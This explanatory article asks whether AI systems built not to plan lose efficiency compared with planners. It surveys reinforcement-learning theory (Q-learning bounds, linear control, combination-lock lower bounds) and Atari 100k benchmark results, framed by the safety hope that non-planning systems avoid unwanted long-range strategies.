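# Is There an Unavoidable Efficiency Tax on AI Systems Designed Not to Plan?

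## What does it mean for an AI system not to plan?

An AI system that acts, whether it plays chess, steers a robot or books a flight, needs some way of choosing what to do next. It can plan, which means predicting the consequences of several courses of action and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. Or it can react, using a rule that goes directly from the current situation to an action. Such a rule can come from long trial and error, or from copying someone who already does the job well. Most of the theory comparing these approaches comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and from imitation learning, in which it learns from a demonstrator's behaviour.

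Some AI safety researchers hope that systems which do not plan will be safer. A planner with a badly specified goal can arrive at a long-range strategy that nobody asked for, because the strategy scores well against that goal. A system with no procedure for finding such strategies should produce fewer of them. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difference with two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works through the possible moves and replies, while the other looks up each move in a giant table, and only the first seems driven by a goal. If planning is part of what makes a system good at its job, a system that does not plan will perform worse, and the larger that loss, the more reason developers have to build planners anyway.

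### A small maze

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a rat in a small maze. The example works equally well with a small robot. The path forks at the entrance. The left branch leads to a second fork, with an empty box on the left and a box worth 4 on the right. The right branch leads to another fork, with boxes worth 2 and 3. A run ends when the robot reaches a box.

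Each fork is a state, the situation the robot is in. Turning left or right is an action. The number in the box is a reward, and the forks themselves give no reward. A run takes two turns, so the horizon, the number of steps over which consequences count, is two. A policy, such as "left at the entrance, right at the next fork", is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, or from taking an action in a state. For a robot that chooses well, the entrance has a value of 4 and the fork on the right-hand branch has a value of 3. A world model predicts what happens next, given the current state and an action. Here it amounts to a map with the rewards marked on it.

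In longer tasks, researchers usually give distant rewards less weight by using a discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1. The system then tries to maximise R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and R₂ is the one after it. At γ = 0.95, an endless stream of rewards of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the system looks roughly 20 steps ahead. At γ = 0, it tries to maximise only the next reward.

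The robot can solve this maze in at least three ways. With a map, it can search the four routes, which are worth 0, 4, 2 and 3, and take the second. Without a map, it can learn a table of six action values over many runs, two for each fork, and always make the turn with the higher value. Or it can copy the route of someone who knows the maze. The simplest form of copying is behaviour cloning, which Zhu (2026) describes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* as ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, and it uses no reward.

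All three robots turn left, then right, and collect 4. Someone who watched a thousand runs could not tell them apart.

The robots behave differently when the maze changes. Suppose the reward in the best box drops from 4 to 1, and someone places each robot directly in that box. The robot with the map corrects one entry, compares the four routes again, and on its next run turns right twice for a reward of 3. The robot with the table doesn't update any entries yet, because it made no turn at a fork during the visit. It has to repeat the old route until its updates carry the effect of the lower reward back to the entrance. Under the common one-step rule known as Q-learning, each action moves its table entry a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward received plus the best value at the next state. If that fraction is a tenth, with no discounting and no exploration, the robot makes twelve more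 runs to that box before it switches. The copying robot never switches unless someone supplies a new demonstration.

Psychologists use much the same test to tell purposeful actions from habits in animals. Sutton and Barto describe a 1981 experiment in which Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and made some of them sick afterward. When they returned the lever, now disconnected, those rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never led to sickness. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Sickness sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect on the second, which suggests that long practice had turned a planned action into a habit.

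### Four things "not planning" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different properties, and a system can have one of them without the rest.

Not planning can mean that the system was trained without a world model. This is the ordinary sense of "model-free": the system learns a policy or a value function directly from experience, as the robot with the table does, while a "model-based" system learns or receives a model and uses it to find or improve a policy. Theorists who prove bounds need a stricter definition. The label describes how a system learned and doesn't specify what happens inside a large neural network when the system acts. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This test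 doesn't require a separate world model, and they found that a model-free network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban passes it. Zhu suggests more loosely that a policy may need to capture some of the environment's dynamics implicitly to act effectively.

"Not planning" can also mean that the system does no search when it acts. It has a reactive policy, which computes the action directly from the observation. Even this distinction is a little blurred, because the robot with the table compares two numbers before it turns, and Sutton and Barto remark that picking the highest-valued action resembles a search on a very small scale. But an entry of 4 does not record which box it came from, so when a box changes, the robot cannot recompute the entry from the table.

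A third property is that the system gets no reward in training for the later consequences of its actions. Sutton and Barto call a learner with γ = 0 "myopic". In the maze, neither turn at the entrance gives an immediate reward, so a myopic robot has no reason to prefer one, even with a perfect map. If it chooses at random, then takes the better box at the next fork, it gets either 4 or 3 and averages 3.5 over many runs. Myopia doesn't reduce a learner's total reward when its actions affect only the immediate reward.

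Finally, "not planning" can mean a limit on a system's authority to act. A robot might have the full map, search every route and display "left, then right", but wait for a person to approve each turn. Proposals for "tool AI", which advises people and leaves the acting to them, set this kind of limit. These systems still do all the planning. The restriction takes human time and attention, which theorems about how fast systems learn don't measure.

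People disagree about which of these would provide the safety they hope for. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that the goal-directed behaviour safety researchers worry about may be close to what model-based learning produces. A reply to the post objects that strong game-playing systems trained without a model, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, also look fairly goal-directed, and that the difference is one of degree. The objection seems right at least in that training a capable system without a world model is weak evidence about what the system does when it acts.

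### Planning in the moment and planning in advance

An AI system can plan at the moment it has to act or beforehand. In decision-time planning, the system starts a fresh computation when it reaches a state, outputs a single action, and usually discards the intermediate results. Alver and Precup (2022) note in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is also called "planning in the now". *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as examples MuZero, which learns a model and searches a tree of possible futures before each move, and PlaNet, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings. In background planning, the system uses its model ahead of time to improve a stored value function or policy, so it only looks up the answer when it has to act.

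The classic case of background planning is Dyna, a family of designs. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) demonstrated it on a navigation task. In the textbook version, after every real step the robot updates its table of action values from what just happened and records the outcome in its model. Then, n times, it picks at random a state and action it has tried before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and updates the table as if that had really happened. When n = 0, this is plain Q-learning.

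Sutton and Barto tested the Dyna-Q algorithm on a maze of 47 states with a reward only at the goal. The robot with no planning steps needed about 25 episodes (runs from start to goal) to reach near-optimal performance. With five planning steps per real step it needed about five episodes, and with fifty it needed three. Halfway through the second episode, the robot without planning had learned only the final step to the goal, because each episode extends the known route back by one step. With fifty planning steps, the simulated updates had already begun to spread a route across much of the maze while the robot was still near the start.

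Both robots act by looking up actions in a table. An inspector who checked for search at the moment of acting would find none in either, although planning shaped nearly all of what one of them learned. A traditional chess program, by contrast, plans at decision time and does no background planning. It receives the rules, searches thousands or millions of positions for each move, scores the furthest ones with a formula that people wrote, and keeps nothing afterwards.

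Speed often determines whether an engineer picks decision-time or background planning. A chess program may have minutes for a move, while a robot that must catch its balance has no time for a deep search. It is less clear which kind performs better. In tasks that call for fast responses, Alver and Precup found that background planning did better when both took their classical forms, but that modern decision-time planners matched or beat their background counterparts. The distinction matters a good deal for how much efficiency a system loses by not planning, because a developer who is forbidden to use search at the moment of acting can still get much of planning's benefit during training.

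### The efficiency tax

The efficiency tax is the extra data or computation a non-planning system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with the best planning system given the same resources.

Data is the part theorists have studied most closely. They call the amount of experience a method needs to reach a given level of performance its sample complexity. The twelve wasted runs in the small maze and the additional episodes in the larger one both add to it.

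Computation is harder to compare, because the two designs can do it at different times and either one can need more. The Dyna robot needed fewer episodes because it did fifty simulated updates for every real one. When choosing a move, though, the robot with a table often needs less computation. In a maze with twenty forks in a row, an exhaustive search has to compare 2²⁰ routes (a little over a million), while the table needs twenty lookups. A comparison that reports only the amount of data used, or only the time per move, can therefore make either design look good.

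The performance ceiling is the limit that remains when data and computation are no longer scarce. The table may lose no performance at that point. Sutton and Barto note that one-step tabular Q-learning converges to the best possible policy if it keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and shrinks its update steps suitably. But the myopic robot's average stays at 3.5 however long it trains, and a robot that copied a demonstrator who always went right twice will keep collecting 3 in a maze that offers 4.

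Calling such a tax unavoidable is a much stronger claim than measuring one. It requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no method in a stated class can do better than a given amount, and a planning method that does do better on the same tasks. The failure of one algorithm proves little, as the small maze shows. The robot needed twelve runs because its update rule moves each entry only a tenth of the way toward its target. If the rule moves entries the whole way, two runs are enough, and if it also credits both turns with the reward at the end of the run, one is enough. No table learner of this kind can learn the route without any runs, because its entries for the entrance change only when it passes through the entrance, whereas the robot with the map needs no further runs. So only one of the twelve runs was unavoidable, and the other eleven were due to the choice of algorithm.

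The 25 episodes in the larger maze deserve the same suspicion. Sutton and Barto warn in an exercise that the non-planning method looks particularly poor there because it passes information back only one step at a time, and that a method passing it back several steps at once would do better. They leave the reader to judge whether such a method could match Dyna.

A bound also applies only to the class of systems it was proved for. A proof about systems that learn without a world model would not apply to a policy that was trained by background planning and then acts by lookup, and a proof about myopic training would not apply to either kind of system.

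## Does learning without a model require more data in theory?

How much extra data a model-free learner needs depends heavily on the environment. In small environments with a finite list of states, a well-designed model-free algorithm needs only modestly more data than the best model-based one, and sometimes no more. In a standard problem from control engineering, a simple model-based method needs less data by a factor that grows with the size of the system. In some large, structured environments, theorists have proved an exponential gap, but only under a rather particular definition of "model-free". These results all concern learning from reward and don't establish how much data a system needs to copy a demonstrator.

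### Small finite environments

Suppose an environment has S states and A actions, and an episode lasts H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The learner can't use experience in one state to draw conclusions about another. Theorists call this the tabular setting, because the learner can store everything it needs to know in a table with an entry for each pair of state and action.

Theorists often measure inefficiency by regret, the total reward a learner loses over T steps compared with a system that followed the best policy from the start. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved that a version of Q-learning has regret of at most about √(H³SAT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. No algorithm can guarantee less than about √(H²SAT), and the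 best model-based algorithms reach that limit. So Q-learning's regret is higher by a factor of at most √H, however many states there are. Because regret grows with the square root of T, Q-learning might need up to H times as much data to reach the same average loss per step, or up to ten times as much in a ten-step task.

Even this factor may be avoidable, since the proof does not rule that out. Before 2018, the only comparable bound for a model-free algorithm grew as T^(4/5) instead of √T, and a better algorithm removed that gap.

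Ordinary Q-learning can do far worse. It often explores by taking the highest-valued action most of the time and a random action occasionally. If the only reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct actions, random tries almost never find it, and the regret can grow to about A^(H/2), which is about a million for 4 actions and 20 steps. Jin and colleagues instead start every table entry at H, the highest total reward possible, and add a bonus that shrinks as 1/√t after t visits. Untried actions then have high estimated values, so the learner tries them.

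They also changed the learning rate, again without using a model. If the t-th update of an entry has a weight of 1/t, the entry is a plain average of all its updates, including early ones made when the value estimates for later steps were still badly wrong. Their rate of (H+1)/(H+t) gives recent updates more weight. With H = 10, the hundredth update has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The guarantee also includes a term of about √(H⁹S³A³), which dominates until T exceeds H⁶S²A². In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, that is 160 billion steps. Jin and colleagues could not tell whether this term reflects the algorithm or only their analysis of it, so their result is strong evidence about very long training runs but much weaker evidence about short ones.

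Q-learning, the model-free method, needs less memory than the model-based algorithms. It stores SAH numbers, while they store S²AH because they estimate the chance of moving from each state to every other. With 1,000 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 10 steps (H), Q-learning stores 40,000 numbers and the model-based algorithms store 40 million.

### Why plain Q-learning wastes samples

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, found a definite gap, at least for plain Q-learning. They gave the learner a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, so exploration doesn't matter. The task has no fixed end, and the discount rate γ makes rewards count for roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead.

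In this setting, plain Q-learning needs about SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples to estimate every action value to within ε. The optimum is SA/((1−γ)³ε²), which a model-based learner reaches by counting how often each action leads to each state and then solving the estimated environment. Plain Q-learning therefore needs 1/(1−γ) times as many samples, or 100 times as many at a discount rate of 0.99. At that rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating every value to within 1 on a scale from 0 to 100 takes about a million samples per state-action pair with a model and 100 million with plain Q-learning.

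The excess comes from one operation in the update rule that the robot with the table used in the small maze. With discounting included, the rule for action a in state s, reward r and next state s′ is:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here η is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Because the entries are noisy estimates, their maximum is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the learner's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. Q-learning passes this extra half point back to the preceding state, where another maximum may add to it.

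Li and colleagues built a four-state environment in which this effect is worst. In one state, the learner can choose between two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and carries a small risk, about 1 in 300 at γ = 0.99, of moving the learner to a state where it gets no reward forever. With a high learning rate, the estimates stay noisy, and with a low one, they take too long to move away from their starting values. With a rate in between, taking the maximum over the two identical actions pushes the estimate up. No constant rate avoids all three problems, and neither does the standard schedule of decreasing rates.

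They also proved that the same kind of update reaches the optimum when each state has only one action, which leaves nothing to maximise over. Since the single-action learner has no model either, this suggests that the cause is taking the maximum over noisy estimates.

Li and colleagues cite a variance-reduced version of Q-learning, due to Wainwright, that matches the optimal sample requirement without using a model. It periodically freezes a reference estimate, averages a large batch of samples to measure the update at that reference accurately, and then uses new samples only to track small departures from it. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) gives the same requirement for this algorithm.

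Model-based learning may still have an advantage when samples are very scarce. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it is optimal at every level of accuracy, while the guarantee for the corrected Q-learning covers only errors below 1. This is a difference in what people have proved, and it doesn't show that Q-learning fails at larger errors.

Having more states does not by itself widen the gap. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (Wang, Yan and Fan, 2022) studies environments with too many states for a table, whose transition probabilities are linear in K known features. K replaces SA in both formulas, and plain Q-learning again needs 1/(1−γ) times as much data as the model-based method.

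### Linear control

Physical systems often follow one rule everywhere, so a learner that identifies the rule in one situation can predict what will happen in others. The simplest well-studied case is the linear quadratic regulator. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and it changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where u is the control input, w is random noise, and A and B are matrices that the learner does not know. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in x and u, so a state twice as far from the target costs four times as much.

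*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) begins with the task of evaluating a fixed controller, u = Kx. The system then follows x′ = Lx + w, where L = A + BK, and the expected future cost from x is proportional to xᵀPx for some matrix P. If the state is one-dimensional and the cost is x², then P = 1/(1 − L²). When L = 0.9, 90% of a disturbance survives each step and P is 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

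The model-based method estimates L by ordinary regression of each state on the previous one, then calculates P from L. The model-free method, least-squares temporal-difference learning, estimates P directly, without estimating L. It chooses P so that the value of each state matches, as closely as possible, the cost of the current step (minus the long-run average cost) plus the value of the next state.

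Tu and Recht compared the expected squared error in P after T steps, as T becomes very large. On a family of systems they chose for the comparison, the error is of order n²/T for the model-based method and at least of order n³/T for the model-free temporal-difference method. The model-free method therefore needs about n times as much data, or ten times as much for a system with ten state variables. This gap exists even though they gave the model-free method the true long-run average cost, which it would normally have to estimate.

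A rough count makes the factor plausible. With n = 10, each step of data gives ten equations about L, which has 100 unknown entries, but only one about P, which has 55. The model-based learner gets more information from each step because it predicts the whole next state, not just a cost.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) cites an older result that helps explain where the model-based advantage comes from. If the model and the value function are both linear in the same features, fitting a model first gives the same answers as learning values directly from the data. The control problem does not meet this condition, because its dynamics are linear in the state but its value function is quadratic. The model-based method uses the fact that a single 10-by-10 matrix governs the system, while temporal-difference learning treats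 the 55 products of state variables as unrelated.

Tu and Recht also proved that no method can beat order n² on this family, so the model-based one is essentially optimal. Their order n³ lower bound applies to one classical model-free algorithm, not to every model-free method. The lower bound for plain Q-learning is limited in the same way. They also compared the model-based approach with policy gradient, which adjusts a controller directly by trial and error, on the task of finding a good controller. Policy gradient needed more data by several factors of the state and input dimensions, even with common techniques for reducing its noise. The systems in that comparison were chosen to be simple enough that policy gradient was sure to converge. They had no penalty on control, and the best controller just cancels the current state.

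In all these results, the model-based learner starts with the right kind of model, because the system really is linear. Tu and Recht mention the practitioners' rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but perform better in the end, since errors in a model can make a planner behave badly.

### An exponential gap

A robot with a camera rarely receives the same image twice, so it cannot learn a separate table entry for each one. It has to generalise, which requires a set of candidate functions to choose from. A model-based learner chooses among candidate models of the environment, and a model-free learner chooses among candidate value functions or policies.

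*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compares a model-based learner with a model-free one. The model-based learner receives a set of possible environments that includes the true one. The model-free learner receives the best value function and the best policy for each environment in the set. Sun and colleagues define a learner as "model-free" if it can examine a state only through the outputs of these functions, so it cannot tell two states apart when every function gives the same output for both.

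Their Theorem 2 concerns a family of environments with horizon H. In these environments, a model-based algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy from a number of trajectories (complete episodes) polynomial in H. For any model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than 2^H trajectories, the family includes an environment where the algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of producing a policy that falls short of the best by more than half the maximum reward.

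The environments in the proof work like combination locks. When H = 30, the learner makes 28 binary choices, and the state records them. The lock then compares the record with a secret code and replaces each wrong digit with a 2. The reward is 1 if the final state contains no 2s and 0 otherwise.

A learner that can read the final state can open the lock after one failed attempt, because the 2s mark the wrong digits and only one code is consistent with them.

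The model-free learner can't use the 2s. Every candidate value function assigns 0 to any final state that contains a 2, so an attempt with one wrong digit looks the same as an attempt with 28 wrong digits. Before the final step, the values reflect only the choices the learner has already made. Sun and colleagues prove this with a second family of locks, in which every wrong attempt leads to the same final state. The model-free learner receives identical information from both families, and in the second family no learner can do better than trying codes one at a time.

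There are 2²⁸ codes, about 268 million. The learner has to try two thirds of them, or about 179 million, to bring the chance of failure below one in three. The theorem's 2^H is about a billion at this horizon, four times the number of codes. This constant factor doesn't matter because the theorem describes only how fast the required number of tries grows, and that number doubles with each additional step.

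A polynomial number of trajectories can still be very large. The general algorithm that Sun and colleagues propose keeps a list of candidate models and picks the one that predicts the highest reward. It then runs the best policy for that model and stops if the policy earns the predicted reward. Otherwise, it finds a step at which the prediction went wrong and removes every model that mispredicts there. For these locks, the number of trajectories in their guarantee grows roughly as H⁹. At H = 30 it is about 2 × 10¹⁸, even before constants and logarithms, far more than trying every code would take. It falls below brute force only at horizons above about 75. Such a guarantee can be very loose, as the two-attempt solution shows, but the exponential separation concerns long horizons. The algorithm also has no obvious efficient implementation, so it may save data but require a very large amount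 of computation.

### What the exponential bound covers

The model-based learner starts with more information in this comparison. It is given that the environment is a lock of exactly this type, with only the code missing. The model-free learner is given functions derived from the same set of locks, but a value function carries less information than the environment it comes from. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their result as a trade-off in which model-based methods can be exponentially more efficient but rely on stronger assumptions.

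A problem can be hard for any algorithm when the learner knows only that the right value function is among its candidates. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) considers learners that know only that the best value function is linear in some given features. It constructs cases with a huge number of possible actions in which any algorithm, with or without a model, needs exponentially many samples, even though the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best. Some of the difficulty in the lock may likewise come from how little the model-free learner knows at the start.

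A set of candidate models doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues describe another lock, in which the final state doesn't reveal which digits were wrong and the right code only makes the reward slightly more likely. The model-based learner needs exponentially many trajectories to solve this lock too.

The bound also depends on the model-free learner having exactly the functions that the locks generate. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues add value functions for some other rewards, such as a reward for having anything except a 2 in the seventh position. With 28 digits, this makes the set of candidate environments 85 times larger. The outputs of the larger set of functions reveal every digit of the final state, so a model-free learner can open the lock after a small, fixed number of attempts. In the tabular setting, the usual set of functions already reveals the complete state, so the restriction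 has no effect. This fits the nearly equal performance that Jin and colleagues found.

A deep network that learns values from raw observations is closer to this richer case. It formally satisfies the definition because, as another appendix shows, a learner can compute the gradients it needs for training from the network's outputs under slightly different weights, without any other access to the observation. But a general-purpose network can represent many functions besides the best value functions for 2²⁸ locks. If two observations differ, some setting of the weights will usually give different outputs for them, so the information is still available to the learner and the theorem no longer applies.

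Such a network can read the 2s but might not use the information in them. Under ordinary Q-learning, the training target for the final state is 0 after every failed attempt, whichever digits are wrong, so nothing in training rewards the network for learning what the 2s mean.

The locks belong to a broader class, factored environments, in which each part of the state depends on only a few parts of the previous state. Even storing the best policy for such an environment can require an impractically large network. Model-free learners can sometimes exploit this structure if they are given it. For example, *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* analyses a model-based and a model-free algorithm for approximately factored environments.

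### Learned models and replayed experience

Many model-free systems store their past transitions and train on them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. This provides much of the benefit of a model. The Dyna robot's model of its 47-state maze only recorded where each action had led, so a robot that replayed stored transitions could make the same updates. Young and colleagues point out that stored experience can be regarded as a simple and perfectly accurate model of everything the learner has observed. A learned model is worth having only if it generalises correctly to transitions the learner has never experienced. A value function can generalise too, so it isn't obvious why a model should generalise better.

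A theorem by Young and colleagues partly answers this question. It compares two ways a learner can use observed transitions when it knows the reward function and has a set of possible deterministic environments. The first is to keep every candidate value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on those transitions, meaning that the value of each observed action equals its reward plus the best value at the next state. This is close to running Q-learning on the stored data until it converges. The second is to discard every environment that contradicts the transitions and keep only the value functions of the remaining environments. The theorem shows that the second procedure never leaves more candidates than the first and sometimes leaves fewer, though in the tabular setting both leave exactly the same ones.

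The lock with 28 digits is an extreme example. After one failed attempt, the Bellman equation rules out only the code that the learner tried, leaving 268,435,455 possible codes. If the learner instead discards every environment that is inconsistent with the final state, only one environment remains.

Young and colleagues also built a small maze, a 3-by-3 grid with a goal in one corner, to see whether ordinary neural networks show the same effect. They trained every learner on all the transitions from single-wall layouts and a limited sample from two-wall layouts. They then checked whether each learner chose the right move in each cell of a two-wall layout, over 30 runs.

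When the two-wall data covered only the moves along the correct path, the model-free learner with replay failed and both model-based learners succeeded. In the single-wall layouts, moving up from a certain cell was always better than moving right, and the value network still preferred up in a layout where up was blocked. The model only had to learn that a wall in the next cell blocks a move, which is true in every layout. When the data covered only the cell furthest from the goal, the model-based learner that simulated ten steps ahead still succeeded, but the one that simulated single steps failed. All three learners succeeded with complete two-wall data and failed with none.

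The advantage therefore depends on the environment's rules being simpler than its value function. Young and colleagues add that their theorem assumes both learners have the same prior knowledge, which is rarely true of real networks. A learner that started with the correct value function would gain nothing from a model.

### Planners that hit the same limit

In the lock, the model-based learner needs less data because it uses what the final state contains. Not all planners do this. Tree search usually treats its model as a black box. It tries an action, receives the next state, and scores the states it reaches. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023) proved in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods* that many planners of this kind also face an exponential bound.

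The theorem covers algorithms that are allowed to simulate a step from any state they have already reached, which is enough for tree search. They can evaluate a new state only with functions learned from their data. The learning procedure must also treat all the numbers that describe a state alike, with no built-in information about which ones matter. Pinon and colleagues argue that this is a natural assumption for a general-purpose learner, and that under mild conditions it holds for randomly initialised neural networks, averaged over their starting weights.

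Each episode in their family of environments begins with a coin toss. On one side, the learner has no control over what happens, and a third of the episodes end in a rewarding state. On the other side is a lock with H − 2 binary digits. Its final state shows which digits are correct and gives a reward only if all of them are. The rewarding final state is the same on both sides.

Any algorithm in the class that makes far fewer than 2^H calls to the environment or simulator has at least a one-in-three chance of ending with a suboptimal policy on some lock. The learned functions never train on final states as inputs, so the numbers that mark right and wrong digits are zero throughout their training data. Every final state of the lock also has the same number of ones, so a procedure that treats all the numbers alike cannot distinguish one failed attempt from another and has nothing to guide its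 search. A planner that already has a perfect simulator uses computation rather than real experience for these calls, but it still needs exponentially many of them.

The method that avoids the need for more data has no world model and does no search. It acts at random for a number of episodes, then picks a final state that gave the highest reward as its goal. About one in six random episodes reaches that state through the side that needs no skill. From the same episodes, the method learns to predict each action from the current state and the episode's final state. To act, it substitutes the goal for the final state and takes the predicted action. Half of all random attempts at the lock get any particular digit right, so the method can learn each digit separately. Pinon and colleagues proved that it finds the optimal policy with a polynomial number of samples and operations. Unlike the algorithm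 of Sun and colleagues, it doesn't need a list of the possible environments.

They also ran an experiment with neural networks that read the states directly, at horizons of up to 50. The goal-conditioned method trained on 1,000 trajectories, while two standard model-free methods, fitted Q-iteration and proximal policy optimisation, received 50 batches of 1,000. Both model-free methods soon failed as the horizon grew, but the goal-conditioned method kept succeeding at much longer horizons. Ordinary deep networks can therefore run into this difficulty even when their input contains the relevant information. The experiment did not include a tree-search planner, and the environments suit the goal-conditioned method unusually well, because it can observe the goal on the uncontrolled side without having to search for it.

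These results make it hard to attribute the exponential scaling to the absence of planning, because tree search can scale exponentially too, and a reactive policy with a goal as an extra input can avoid it. Pinon and colleagues list other approaches that their bound does not cover. Some involve planning, such as symbolic planners that inspect the rules inside a model. Others train a network to produce actions from a desired future state or total reward. The researchers caution that these methods will not necessarily solve the locks efficiently, and that some are unsound in environments with randomness, where a bad action can lead to a good result by luck.

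The goal-conditioned method is an exception because it avoids the exponential data requirement without any search. But it does so by choosing an outcome and then acting to bring it about, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to gain safety by giving up planning.

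## Do systems that plan learn faster in experiments?

Planning systems have often learned faster than the model-free systems of their day, but their lead has tended to shrink once researchers put similar effort into model-free ones. On Atari games, a model-free system matched the planners in 2023. In simulated robotics, planners now lead on some of the hardest tasks, while a system that never searches does about as well on many others. Learning to predict what happens next also helps a system that never uses its predictions to compare actions, so it is hard to tell how much of any lead comes from planning.

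### Two hours of Atari

Much of the evidence comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games for the Atari 2600 console. A system may take 100,000 actions in each game, which amounts to just under two hours of play. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play counts as 0 and a professional human tester, who had about two hours of practice, counts as 1. In a few games the systems score many times the human level, which pulls up the mean. Many papers therefore also report the median over games, or the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of all runs.

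*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark and a system called SimPLe. SimPLe learns a model of the game that predicts the next frame and reward from the last four frames and an action. It repeatedly plays the real game for 6,400 actions, improves the model, and trains its policy on at least 800,000 actions simulated by the model. In total, it takes about 100,000 real actions and 15.2 million simulated ones. The finished policy does no search, so SimPLe is a background planner, like the Dyna robot.

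Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, which combines six improvements to deep Q-learning. On more than half the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much play to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much.

But they had tuned Rainbow for runs of a million steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) retuned it for short runs in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* They trained the network after every action instead of every fourth, started training after 1,600 actions instead of 20,000, and counted 20 steps of real reward instead of 3 before relying on the network's value estimate. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher on 17 of the 26 games and trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, about a fifth of the number SimPLe had simulated.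 Kaiser and colleagues then improved SimPLe, and in their final count each system scored higher on 13 games, so most of SimPLe's original lead had come from how Rainbow was tuned.

van Hasselt and colleagues had expected something like this, because replay already works like a perfect model of the states that the system has visited. They also trained neural networks on a grid world from Sutton and Barto's textbook, and found that Q-learning with replay gained about as much from extra updates as Dyna-Q did. They thought a model would be more useful for choosing actions from the current state. A planner that heads for a shortcut that doesn't exist will at least discover that it isn't there, whereas a policy that trains on the imaginary shortcut may just learn the error.

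MuZero uses its model in this way, but its tree search didn't help much when data was scarce. In Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, MuZero had a mean score of 0.56 on Atari 100k, below the 0.70 of SPR, a model-free system. Ye and colleagues thought that MuZero's model had too little to learn from, because it trained only on rewards, values and recommended actions. In their version, EfficientZero, the model also learns to predict the network's internal description of the next real screen. They also changed how the model predicts rewards and how the system learns from old play. EfficientZero reached a mean of 1.90 and a median of 1.16 in the text of their results (their abstract gives 1.94 and 1.09). It was the first system to beat the human scores on both measures with so little play.

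Without the extra prediction task, the mean fell to 0.88 and the median to 0.34. SPR, which trains on a very similar task but never searches, had a median of 0.42. So search and the prediction task did about equally well on their own, and the combination did far better. This is good evidence that search helped, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

Two years later, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, matched EfficientZero with a model-free system called BBF. It keeps SPR's prediction task and has a much larger network. It makes eight training updates per action and regularly resets part of the network so that it doesn't overfit to early play. It also raises the discount rate from 0.97 to 0.997 after each reset, which lengthens its effective horizon from about 33 steps to about 333. Schwarzer and colleagues compiled these scores:

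| System | Use of prediction | IQM | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned Rainbow (2019) | None | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.350 |
| SPR (2021) | Training task only | 0.337 | 0.396 | 0.616 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Training task and tree search | 1.020 | 1.116 | 1.945 |
| IRIS (2023) | Trains its policy inside a world model | 0.501 | 0.289 | 1.046 |
| SR-SPR (2023) | Training task only | 0.631 | 0.685 | 1.272 |
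| BBF (2023) | Training task only | 1.045 | 0.917 | 2.247 |

BBF's lead on the IQM is too small to mean much, especially since EfficientZero's figures come from only three runs per game. EfficientZero has the higher median and beats the human score on 14 games, against 12 for BBF. They do well on different games. EfficientZero scores more than six times as much as BBF on Asterix, but only a ninth as much on Kangaroo. BBF takes much less computing power to train, about ten hours on half of one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, while EfficientZero takes about eight and a half hours on four graphics chips and about 512 processor cores.

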